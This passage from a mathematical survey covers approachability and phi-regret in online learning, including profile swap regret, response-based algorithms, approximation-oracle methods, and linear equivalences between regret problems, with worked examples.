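For $d$ simultaneous yes-or-no events, the best method depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$. A grid needs $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(d)}$ rounds, and Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm needs $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$. An earlier method without a grid needed $\exp(\tilde O(d/\varepsilon^2))$, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms. If the hidden constants in the exponents are 1, then 20 events at accuracy 0.1 take $10^{20}$ rounds with a grid and about $10^{13}$ with Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm. At accuracy 0.01, the grid takes $10^{40}$ rounds and their algorithm about $10^{130}$.

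This is consistent with the pseudonorm theorem. The calibration error of a transcript is easy to compute, but the learner's action is a distribution over all possible forecasts, so the dimension $n$ is the number of grid points, which is exponential in $d$.

### A regret that is hard to compute and easy to keep low

Testing the third condition requires a regret that nobody can compute quickly in a problem of moderate dimension. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) provides one. It studies games, including Bayesian games and games with several moves, in which a learner picks a point $x$ of one polytope, an opponent picks a point $y$ of another, and payoffs are linear in $x$ and in $y$.

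Swap regret has no single definition when the learner plays points in a shape such as a square, because a point can be a mixture of corners in more than one way. The centre is a mixture of the lower-left and upper-right corners and also of the other two, and a rule that replaces corners can treat the two mixtures differently. *Profile swap regret* is defined from $\phi$, the average of the product tables $x_t\otimes y_t$, whose entries are the products of the players' coordinates. If $\phi$ is written as a weighted average of tables $x_k\otimes y_k$, the learner's gains from replacing each $x_k$ with a best reply to $y_k$ can be averaged with the same weights. Profile swap regret is $T$ times the smallest average gain over all ways of writing $\phi$ in this form. It is zero exactly when $\phi$ is a mixture of pairs in which the learner plays a best reply.

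This definition matters because some learners are easy to exploit. In repeated auctions, a seller who knows that a buyer uses a standard low-regret algorithm can take the buyer's entire surplus. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that an opponent can't gain from such manipulation in the long run if and only if the learner's profile swap regret grows more slowly than $T$. The opponent then earns no more per round than by committing to one strategy and letting the learner reply.

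They also prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance from a given table $\phi$ to the set of tables with zero regret, even in Bayesian games. (Their abstract states the result for profile swap regret, but the theorem concerns this distance.) An algorithm for the distance could be used to maximise linear functions over the set. One such function is the opponent's payoff, whose maximum over the set is what the opponent earns by committing to its best strategy, and approximating that maximum is NP-hard.

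Yet a learner can keep the same distance, multiplied by $T$, to order $\sqrt T$ in polynomial time. The constraints in this problem are the functions $u(x,y)$ with bounded coefficients that are at most zero whenever $x$ is a best reply to $y$. Checking whether a function belongs to this set is hard. Replacing the set with a simpler, larger one doesn't work directly, because every larger set contains constraints that the learner can't always satisfy. The learner starts with a larger set anyway and repairs it during play:

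1. The regret learner proposes a constraint $u$ from the larger set.
2. A linear programme looks for an action $x$ with $u(x,y)\le0$ for every $y$. If there is one, the learner plays it.
3. If not, the linear programme finds a $y^*$ with $u(x,y^*)>0$ for every $x$. Let $x^*$ be the best reply to $y^*$. Every true constraint is at most zero at $(x^*,y^*)$, so the learner can cut $u$ away from the set.

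Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call step 3 a semi-separation oracle and credit the technique to earlier work on linear swap regret. The oracle rejects a false constraint only when that constraint would stop the learner from acting. The learner satisfies the remaining false constraints too, so they do no harm.

The third condition of the pseudonorm theorem is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The hardness result concerns arbitrary tables, whereas low regret is a property of the transcripts the learner produces. The method for turning a learner into an offline solver doesn't apply either, because it gets the answer from the learner's total loss, and here the learner's payoffs don't show how far a given table is from the set.

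### Replying instead of projecting

Another method never examines the target set. Its authors, Bernstein and Shimkin, called it response-based approachability in 2015. It assumes only that the learner can compute a good reply to any *known* move of the adversary. Let $U$ be the total of all past payoffs minus the total of some points that the learner has chosen from the target. In each round:

1. Solve the zero-sum game in which the learner minimises, and the adversary maximises, the inner product of $U$ with the payoff. This gives an action $p$ for the learner and a move $\hat\ell$ for the adversary.
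2. Play $p$.
3. Choose as the new target point $s$ the payoff of the good reply to $\hat\ell$, which lies in the target by definition.

Whatever the adversary does, the new payoff $v$ satisfies $\langle U,v\rangle\le\langle U,s\rangle$, because the action $p$ keeps $\langle U,v\rangle$ at or below the value of the game and every reply to $\hat\ell$ yields at least that value. The squared length of $U$ therefore grows by at most $|v-s|^2$ per round. If payoffs have length at most 1, then after $T$ rounds the average payoff is within $2/\sqrt T$ of the average target point, which lies in the target because the target is convex.

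Anagnostides and colleagues base their swap-regret algorithm on this method, and contrast it with Blackwell's method, which has to find the nearest point of the target set. For profile swap regret, the good reply is the learner's best reply. Solving one zero-sum game and computing one best reply per round is then enough to keep $T$ times the distance to the target set at most $2\sqrt T$, even though computing that distance is NP-hard. The bound is on Euclidean distance, so it can be loose for problems that depend only on the largest violation.

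### Approachability with approximation algorithms

All these methods assume that the learner can optimise over both players' action sets. Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, drop this assumption. For example, the learner might have to choose a vertex cover, or the adversary a cut in a network, when there are only approximation algorithms for finding the best cover or cut. They assume that all actions and payoffs are non-negative and that smaller payoffs are better.

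The learner may then be unable to reach the original target or even a scaled copy of it. Suppose the learner picks a number $x$ between 1 and 2, the payoff is $(x,1)$, and the target is the point $(1,1)$. An oracle that always returns $x=2$ is a valid approximation algorithm with factor 2. A learner who relies on it always gets $(2,1)$, which is neither the target nor its double, $(2,2)$. But $(2,1)$ is at least as good as $(2,2)$ in every coordinate, so Garber and Massalha aim for the set of all vectors that are at least as good as some point of the scaled target.

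If the learner's set has an approximation factor $\alpha\ge1$ and the adversary's has a factor $\beta\le1$, the target set must be scaled by $\alpha/\beta$. When the learner picks vertex covers and the adversary picks cuts, this ratio is $2/0.878$, or about 2.3. The distance to the scaled set then falls at the optimal rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

The algorithm replaces the half-space oracle with one that returns two points. The first does at least as well as the best action in the scaled problem, up to a small error, but may lie outside the action set. The second is in the action set, and each of its coordinates is no larger than the corresponding coordinate of the first. Since payoffs are non-negative and linear, the second point is at least as good as the first in every payoff coordinate.

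The algorithm makes a polynomial but large number of oracle calls. If only one of the two sets has an approximation oracle, it makes order $T^2$ calls in total, or about 10,000 per round in a game of 10,000 rounds. If both sets have one, it makes order $T^3$ calls to the learner's oracle, or about $10^8$ per round in the same game.

### Approaching a smaller target when the adversary allows it

If an adversary uses only some of its possible moves, the learner could aim for a smaller target. In *opportunistic approachability*, the adversary's moves lie in a convex set $Q$ that the learner doesn't know. The learner has to approach the set $S(Q)$ of all averages of the payoffs from good replies to moves in $Q$. The first algorithm, from 2014, replied to calibrated forecasts of the adversary's moves. With standard forecasting methods, its distance from $S(Q)$ shrinks like $T^{-O(1/d)}$, where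 $d$ is the dimension of the adversary's moves, and it takes time exponential in $d$.

Marinov, Mohri and colleagues (2026) avoid forecasting in *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability*. They divide the game into blocks and use two learners. An outer learner fixes a direction for each block, and an inner learner finds actions with a small payoff in that direction. The response-based method doesn't work directly, because solving the zero-sum game in its first step requires the set $Q$.

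A simple version of the algorithm averages the adversary's moves after each block. This average lies in $Q$ because $Q$ is convex, so the payoff of the good reply to it lies in $S(Q)$ and can serve as the target point. If the inner learner has low regret, its average payoff in the chosen direction is nearly as small as the target point's. With blocks of $B$ rounds and an action set of dimension $n$, the inner learner adds an error of order $n/\sqrt B$. The outer learner moves only once per block, so it adds an error of order $\sqrt{B/T}$. The best choice is $B=n\sqrt T$, which gives a distance of order $\sqrt n\,T^{-1/4}$.

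Marinov and colleagues prove this rate for an algorithm that takes polynomial time per round. A second algorithm reaches a distance of order $n^{1/3}T^{-1/3}$, but its computing time may be exponential in $n$. Ignoring constants, the polynomial-time algorithm needs $n/\varepsilon$ times as many rounds as the second to reach a distance of $\varepsilon$. For $n=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it needs about a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for the second.

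If a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the adversary's moves may lie outside $Q$, the distance grows by a term of order $(\varepsilon n)^{1/3}$. With $n=10$ and one move in a thousand outside $Q$, $(\varepsilon n)^{1/3}$ is already about 0.2. All their algorithms for this version take time exponential in the dimension of the payoff, unless the problem meets extra conditions, such as a bound on how fast good replies change with the adversary's move.

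An efficient algorithm reaches the optimal rate of $T^{-1/2}$ when the adversary's moves have at most two dimensions or the payoff is a single number. This result leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can do the same in higher dimensions, or whether $T^{-1/3}$ is the best possible rate there.

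## Which reductions keep the optimal rate, and do they make the problem easier?

Reducing approachability to online linear optimisation can make the rate far worse, so Dann and colleagues look for reductions that keep the optimal rate. With such a reduction, researchers could replace an arbitrary approachability problem with one from a better-understood class, such as external regret, and look for good algorithms there.

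### Tight and approximate reductions

A *tight reduction* between two instances turns any algorithm for either instance into an algorithm for the other with the same worst-case loss, so both have the same rate. With a *$c$-approximate reduction*, the conversion in each direction can increase the loss by a factor of up to $c$ once the game is long enough, so the rates differ by a factor of at most $c$.

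Dann and colleagues warn in a footnote that, without limits on the translation, essentially any two regret problems with the same rate would count as equivalent under these definitions. Given an algorithm for one problem, the translation could compute its worst-case loss and return any algorithm for the other problem with the same worst-case loss. Problems with different rates can be rescaled to match, because multiplying every loss by a constant multiplies the rate by the same constant. For example, the game on the unit disc has a rate of 1 and the two-expert game has a rate of about 0.40. Multiplying the experts' losses by about 2.5 would make the two problems count as equivalent, although their actions are unrelated.

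Requiring the translation to be fast would keep the definition from being trivial, but it would make negative results very hard to prove. If a problem has a fast optimal algorithm, a "translation" from any other problem with the same rate can ignore its input and run that algorithm. Ruling out every fast translation would therefore mean proving that the problem has no fast optimal algorithm. Dann and colleagues instead restrict the form of the translation.

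### Adding the benchmark to the action

Their main positive result is a tight reduction from any approachability problem to improper phi-regret, where a rule may send an action outside the action set. Take an instance with actions $p$, losses $\ell$ and constraints $u$. In the new problem, the learner names a constraint $v$ along with its action $p$. The combined action is $v\otimes p$, the table of all products of a coordinate of $v$ with a coordinate of $p$, and its loss is $-v(p,\ell)$. There is one rule for each constraint $u$:

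$$\phi_u(v\otimes p)=(v+u)\otimes p .$$

The regret against $\phi_u$ in a single round is the learner's loss minus the loss after applying the rule:

$$-v(p,\ell)-\big[-(v+u)(p,\ell)\big]=u(p,\ell).$$

Summing over rounds and taking the largest value over $u$ gives exactly the approachability loss, so the two losses agree on every sequence of play, not only in the worst case. The learner converts an algorithm in one direction by dropping $v$ and in the other by attaching any $v$. (For $\phi_u$ to be a linear function of the table, the table has to determine $p$, which is ensured by giving every constraint an extra coordinate that always equals 1.) The rules are improper because $v+u$ usually isn't in the constraint set. For example, if the constraints are mixtures with weights that add up to 1, the weights of $v+u$ add up to 2.

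In the diagonal game, for example, suppose the learner plays $x=0.3$, the adversary plays $y=0.8$, and we measure the regret for the constraint $y-x$. If the learner attached $x-y$, its loss is 0.5 and the rule changes it to 0. If the learner attached $y-x$, its loss is $-0.5$ and the rule changes it to $-1$. The regret is 0.5 either way, which is how much this round violates the constraint.

Since $v$ always cancels, the learner doesn't need to name a constraint. We can write each constraint as $u(p,\ell)=\langle M_up,\ell\rangle$ for a matrix $M_u$, adding constant coordinates to $p$ and $\ell$ if necessary. We then give every action extra coordinates that always equal 0, let the losses act only on those coordinates, and let the rule for $u$ map $(p,0)$ to $(p,-M_up)$. The regret in each round is again $u(p,\ell)$. This shorter construction, which isn't in the paper, shows that the new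 problem is the old one in different notation.

### Must every rule have a fixed point?

Dann and colleagues' two descriptions of improper phi-regret don't quite match. In their introduction, the term covers any class of rules that may leave the action set but still allow sublinear regret, whereas their formal definition requires every rule to have a fixed point in the action set.

The problems they construct fit only the wider description. The rule $\phi_u$ moves every combined action by $u\otimes p$. If $u$ is a non-zero constraint and the action set excludes the origin, this shift is never zero, so $\phi_u$ has no fixed point. Sublinear regret is still possible whenever the original problem satisfies Blackwell's condition, because the regret equals the approachability loss.

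This doesn't contradict their theorem that fixed points are necessary, because the theorem assumes that the adversary can choose a loss vector in every direction. In the constructed problem, the losses cover very few directions. For swap regret with ten actions, the combined actions have 1,000 coordinates (100 for the constraints times ten for the actions), but the losses span at most ten dimensions.

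The shorter construction does better when the original loss set contains a small ball around zero. An action that satisfies $u$ against every loss in the ball must have $M_up=0$, so it is a fixed point of the rule. Fishelson and Mohri prove that, for such loss sets, Blackwell's condition holds exactly when every rule has a fixed point in the action set. Different rules may have different fixed points, and a rule may send actions that are not its fixed points outside the set.

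For other loss sets, no construction that matches the losses round by round can always provide fixed points, which are actions at which the constraint equals zero whatever the adversary does. The diagonal game has no fixed point, because no $x$ makes $x-y$ zero for every $y$. So the theorem that approachability reduces tightly to improper phi-regret is true with the wider description, but the narrower one excludes even this simple game.

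### Translating with a single matrix

To find out which regret problems are really the same, Dann and colleagues study *linear equivalences*. These are tight reductions in which affine maps translate the actions and the losses in both directions, and each rule $\phi$ has a partner $\phi'$ with the same regret in every round. The simplest kind uses one invertible matrix $S$ and leaves the actions alone:

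$$\phi'(p)=p+S\big(\phi(p)-p\big),\qquad \ell'=(S^{\top})^{-1}\ell .$$

The matrix transforms the displacement $\phi(p)-p$ that a rule $\phi$ causes, and the change in the losses offsets this, so $\langle p-\phi(p),\ell\rangle=\langle p-\phi'(p),\ell'\rangle$. A fixed point of $\phi$ is also a fixed point of $\phi'$.

Dann and colleagues prove that one matrix is enough if the problems are *minimal*, meaning that neither player could give up part of its set without changing the rate. The experts problem with losses between 0 and 1 isn't minimal, because the adversary never needs the loss vector in which every expert loses 1. That vector has the same effect on regret as a vector of zeros. The results below are therefore safest to read as results about translations by a single matrix.

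Weighted regret shows how such a translation can help. Suppose a learner follows three experts, and regret against them counts with weights 1, 2 and 3. Ignoring the weights is only a 3-approximate reduction, because an unweighted guarantee of $R$ becomes a weighted guarantee of $3R$. Instead, one can build the weight into the rule:

$$w_i\big(\langle p,\ell\rangle-\langle\phi_i(p),\ell\rangle\big)=\langle p,\ell\rangle-\big\langle w_i\phi_i(p)-(w_i-1)p,\;\ell\big\rangle .$$

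This is exact, but the new rules are improper. From the uniform distribution, the rule for the second expert leads to $(-\frac13,\frac53,-\frac13)$, which has negative probabilities. Now take $S$ to be one third of the identity, so that every displacement shrinks by a factor of 3 and every loss grows by the same factor. The rule for the second expert becomes "move two thirds of all probability to expert 2", which leads to $(\frac19,\frac79,\frac19)$. All the rules now stay inside the simplex, and the regret in every round is unchanged. In general, the factor is the largest weight. (The paper's introduction divides the losses by 3 in this example, but its theorem correctly multiplies them.)

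### External regret in disguise

A regret problem is linearly equivalent to an external regret problem if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Every rule has exactly one fixed point in the affine span of the action set, which is the smallest flat space that contains the set.
- Any two rules differ by a constant vector that doesn't depend on the action.

The rules of external regret are constant, so each has a single fixed point and any two differ by a constant. An invertible $S$ preserves both properties, so both conditions are necessary. For the converse, Dann and colleagues pick one rule with fixed point $q$ and choose $S$ to turn the displacement at each action $p$ into $q-p$. The translated rule then sends every action to $q$. The other rules differ from it by constants, so they become constant too.

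One of their examples has actions $(x,y)$ with $x+y=1$ and the rules

$$\phi_\alpha(x,y)=\big(x,\;(2-\alpha)y-\alpha x\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

The rule for $\alpha=\frac12$ sends $(\frac23,\frac13)$ to $(\frac23,\frac16)$, whose entries do not sum to 1. But each $\phi_\alpha$ has exactly one fixed point, $(1-\alpha,\alpha)$, and any two of the rules differ by a constant. The matrix $S=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$ turns $\phi_\alpha$ into the rule that always returns $(1-\alpha,\alpha)$, and the losses $(\ell_1,\ell_2)$ into $(\ell_1+\ell_2,\ \ell_1)$. The problem is therefore a two-expert game in which the first expert loses $\ell_2$ more than the second.

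With losses between 0 and 1, as in the paper, the second expert is never worse than the first. A learner who always follows the second expert therefore has zero regret, and the rate is zero. If the losses may range from $-1$ to 1 instead, the problem is exactly the usual two-expert game, which the algorithm of Greenstreet and colleagues solves optimally.

Swap regret fails both conditions. With three or more experts, the rule "move A's probability to B" has many fixed points, because it leaves unchanged every distribution that gives A no probability. The difference between this rule and "move A's probability to C" is also proportional to A's probability. Weighted external regret fails the second condition unless all the weights are equal. So the weighted problem above is equivalent to a proper phi-regret problem, whose rules stay inside the action set, but not to an external regret problem.

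### Rules that no matrix can make proper

Some improper problems aren't linearly equivalent to any proper one. In the simplest example, the learner chooses a distribution over three actions, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the rules are all mixtures of

$$(p_1-p_2,\;p_1+p_2,\;p_3),\quad(p_1+p_3,\;p_2,\;p_3-p_1),\quad(p_1,\;p_2-p_3,\;p_2+p_3).$$

For the mixture with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the displacement is $\phi(p)-p=-Mp$, where

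$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&a&-b\\-a&0&c\\b&-c&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. Multiplying it by $(c,b,a)$ gives zero. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so $(c,b,a)$ is a distribution, and the rule leaves it unchanged. Every rule therefore has a fixed point, and regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible.

The three basic constraints are $p_2\ell_1\le p_1\ell_2$, $p_1\ell_3\le p_3\ell_1$ and $p_3\ell_2\le p_2\ell_3$. A learner who knew the next loss vector could satisfy all three with equality by choosing probabilities in proportion to the losses. No single distribution satisfies them against every loss vector, because that would require all three probabilities to be zero.

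Suppose a matrix $S$ made all the rules proper. The translated rules would keep the total probability at 1, so the entries of $SMp$ would add up to zero for every $M$ in the family and every distribution $p$. Let $v$ be the vector of column sums of $S$, which is non-zero because $S$ is invertible. Then $v^{\top}M=0$ for every $M$ in the family. For the first basic rule, this means the first two entries of $v$ are zero, and for the second, the first and third are zero. So $v=0$, which is a contradiction.

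A common vector $v$ isn't enough to make the rules proper, however. Suppose that at a corner of the action set, one rule moves the action by $w$ and another moves it by a negative multiple of $w$. After any translation, the two displacements still point in opposite directions. A corner has no room for this, because it can't lie strictly between two points of the set. Dann and colleagues found an example by computer search. It is built from two linear maps, $A$ and $B$, which act on the corners of the simplex as follows:

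| Corner | Image under $A$ | Image under $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | $(-6,2,4)$ | $(10,6,-16)$ |
| $(0,1,0)$ | $(8,-1,-7)$ | $(-3,-6,9)$ |
| $(0,0,1)$ | $(-9,-9,18)$ | $(-7,10,-3)$ |

The rules send $p$ to $p+sAp+tBp$ for $s$ and $t$ between $-1$ and 1. The entries of each image add up to zero, so every rule keeps the total probability at 1. For $s=1$, a direct calculation gives a fixed point proportional to

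$$(72t^2-46t+81,\;\;142t^2-82t+72,\;\;42t^2+16t+10),$$

whose entries are positive for every $t$. But at the corner $(1,0,0)$, the rule with $s=1$ and $t=0$ leads to $(-5,2,4)$, and the rule with $s=-1$ and $t=0$ leads to $(7,-2,-4)$.

### A test for polytopes

If the action set has $N$ corners and the rules are mixtures of $K$ basic rules, a computer can decide whether a suitable matrix exists. A translated rule is proper exactly when it sends every corner into the action set. For basic rule $\phi_i$ and corner $p_j$, this means that

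$$p_j+S\big(\phi_i(p_j)-p_j\big)$$

is a weighted average of the corners. These are linear constraints on the $d^2$ entries of $S$ and the $KN^2$ weights. The skew-symmetric example has 9 entries and 27 weights.

The matrices that satisfy the constraints form a convex set that always contains $S=0$, so the algorithm must check whether the set also contains an invertible matrix. It solves a series of linear programs to find matrices in the set that span all of its directions, and then tests a random combination of them. The determinant is a polynomial in the entries of the matrix, so it is either zero for all combinations or non-zero for almost all of them, and one random test gives the correct answer with probability 1, apart from rounding errors. When a translation exists, the algorithm also finds one.

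The running time is polynomial in $N$, $K$ and $d$, so the algorithm is fast only for sets with few corners and rules. A cube in 30 dimensions, for example, has about a billion corners. Dann and colleagues expect that the test extends to sets for which the algorithm can only check whether a given $S$ is allowed.

### What a tight reduction provides

A tight reduction carries over every lower bound and every algorithm, including algorithms found later. A linear equivalence does this while adding only one multiplication by a $d\times d$ matrix per round, but it doesn't provide an algorithm for either problem.

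The general theorem that every approachability problem is an improper phi-regret problem helps least, because every phi-regret problem is also an approachability problem. The new class is therefore as broad as the original. Reducing a problem to external regret would help us understand it better, but only very structured problems allow this. Even then, the result is still an online linear optimisation problem, and no fast near-optimal algorithm is known for those in general.

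A change of coordinates can still make a simple algorithm much better. Anagnostides and colleagues use one for linear swap regret, where the rules are all affine maps from the action set to itself. Replacing each action $p$ by $Ap$ and each loss $\ell$ by $(A^{\top})^{-1}\ell$, for an invertible matrix $A$, leaves this regret unchanged. But the guarantee of their algorithm depends on Euclidean lengths, which do change. It is

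$$4\sqrt T\cdot\max|\ell|\sqrt{|p|^2+1}\cdot\max\|\phi\|,$$

where $\|\phi\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of a rule.

For example, let the action set be the rectangle with $|p_1|\le100$ and $|p_2|\le1$, and let the losses be all vectors for which no action gains or loses more than 1. Some rules multiply the second coordinate by 100 to get the first, so $\|\phi\|$ can be about 100, and the guarantee is about $40{,}000\sqrt T$. Dividing the first coordinate by 100 turns the rectangle into a square, and the guarantee falls to $9.8\sqrt T$. This rescaling doesn't change the best possible regret. For general sets, Anagnostides and colleagues choose coordinates in which the largest ellipsoid inside the set is a ball.

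### Why it helps if the rules are proper

Proper problems aren't always easy, but some useful methods work only for them.

Many algorithms for phi-regret have to find an action that the current rule leaves unchanged. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) describes a shortcut for a learner who may randomise. The learner starts at any action $x$, applies the rule $\phi$ repeatedly, and plays one of the $n$ points $x,\phi(x),\dots,\phi^{n-1}(x)$ uniformly at random. The intermediate points cancel, so the average displacement is $(\phi^n(x)-x)/n$. On the simplex, its coordinates sum to at most 0.01 in absolute value after 200 steps. The rule doesn't have to be linear, but it has to keep every point inside the action set. In the skew-symmetric example, the first basic rule sends $(0,1,0)$ to $(-1,1,0)$, which the learner can't play.

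*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) notes that any efficient phi-regret algorithm yields an efficient way to compute such randomised fixed points, an observation it credits to Hazan and Kale. A fast learner therefore has to do this computation, at least implicitly. The paper also gives a new way to get low phi-regret by forecasting. The learner forecasts the next loss vector as $q$ and plays $\sigma(q)$, the best action against $q$. Multicalibration makes the forecast errors nearly uncorrelated with the vector $\sigma(q)-\phi(\sigma(q))$, for every rule $\phi$. A proper rule can't improve on $\sigma(q)$ under the forecast loss, so it can't improve much in total under the real losses. An improper rule might improve on it substantially, because it can lead to a point better than every allowed action.

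TreeSwap, which two groups published independently in 2024, is a third method of this kind. With $d$ actions, it brings average swap regret below $\varepsilon$ in $(\ln d/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, so for fixed $\varepsilon$ the number of rounds grows only polynomially in $\ln d$. It compares its play with transformed actions, which must also be allowed.

Fishelson and Mohri show how a linear equivalence extends TreeSwap to some improper problems. Let $Q$ be any linear map from the simplex to itself, and let $\phi(p)=2p-Qp$, which moves $p$ in the opposite direction from $Q$. If $Q$ moves all of A's probability to B, then $\phi$ sends $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(1,0)$ but sends $(0.8,0.2)$ to $(1.6,-0.6)$, which is outside the simplex. Taking $S$ to be minus the identity reverses the displacements and the signs of the losses, which leaves ordinary swap regret. If the loss set is symmetric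 about the origin, TreeSwap gives the same guarantee as before.

A proper version of a problem may not lead to the most useful algorithm. In orthant calibration, which Fishelson and Mohri also study, a forecaster announces a distribution over the $2^d$ sign patterns of $d$ quantities, and then sees the quantities. Over the rounds in which it announced a given pattern, the average of each quantity should have the announced sign. The error in meeting this condition is half of a proper phi-regret, in which pattern $o$ has loss $-\langle o,y\rangle$ for outcome $y$ and each rule may flip one sign of each pattern. Running one regret learner per pattern needs on the order of $2^d\ln(d+1)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. Fishelson and Mohri's forecasting algorithm needs $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds and never lists the patterns. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about $10^{33}$ rounds compared with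 $10^{20}$, if the hidden constants are 1.

### What the impossibility results leave open

Irreducible problems aren't necessarily hard to solve. Fishelson and Mohri give a family in which actions and losses both come from the unit ball in $d$ dimensions. Its constraints are

$$\tfrac12\big\langle \ell,\;\alpha p+S(p-e)\big\rangle\le0,$$

where $e$ is a fixed unit vector, $\alpha\ge0$, $S$ is now any skew-symmetric matrix, and $\alpha^2$ plus the squared largest stretch of $S$ is at most 1. Each constraint has an action that makes it zero for every loss, but no action does this for all of them, and any fixed action leaves some violation of at least ¼ in the worst case. At the point $-e$, two of the rules point in opposite directions, so no matrix makes the family proper.

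Yet any known loss $\ell$ has an easy reply, which is $e$ minus its component along $\ell$. This action is orthogonal to $\ell$ and differs from $e$ by a multiple of $\ell$. A skew-symmetric matrix maps every vector to one orthogonal to it, so all the constraints are exactly zero. Fishelson and Mohri use this reply to derive an explicit algorithm whose average violation is of order $1/\ln T$ in any dimension. Halving a bound of this form requires squaring the number of rounds.

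The response-based method from the previous section works here too. The payoff vectors have length at most 1 after scaling, and the coefficients of each constraint have a total length of at most $\sqrt d$, so the average violation is at most $2\sqrt{d/T}$. Each round only requires solving a least-squares problem over the ball. The violation bound guarantees an average violation of at most 0.1 after $400d$ rounds, so the $1/\ln T$ bound is better only in very high dimensions. So an efficient algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ exists for a problem that no linear equivalence can make proper, although it is unclear whether $\sqrt d$ is the right dependence on the dimension.

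Linear equivalence is also stronger than near-optimal regret requires, because it preserves the regret of every round. With two experts, swap regret is at most twice external regret, so any algorithm for external regret solves the swap regret problem within a factor of 2, even though the two problems aren't linearly equivalent. With $K$ experts, the ordinary reduction to online linear optimisation preserves the rate up to a constant, because $K$ copies of Hedge solve the reduced problem with regret of the same order as the optimal swap regret.

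Dann and colleagues characterise only exact equivalences. Fishelson and Mohri likewise note that their example rules out one common change of coordinates but not every reduction. Neither paper determines which improper problems can be translated into proper ones quickly and with at most a constant-factor loss.
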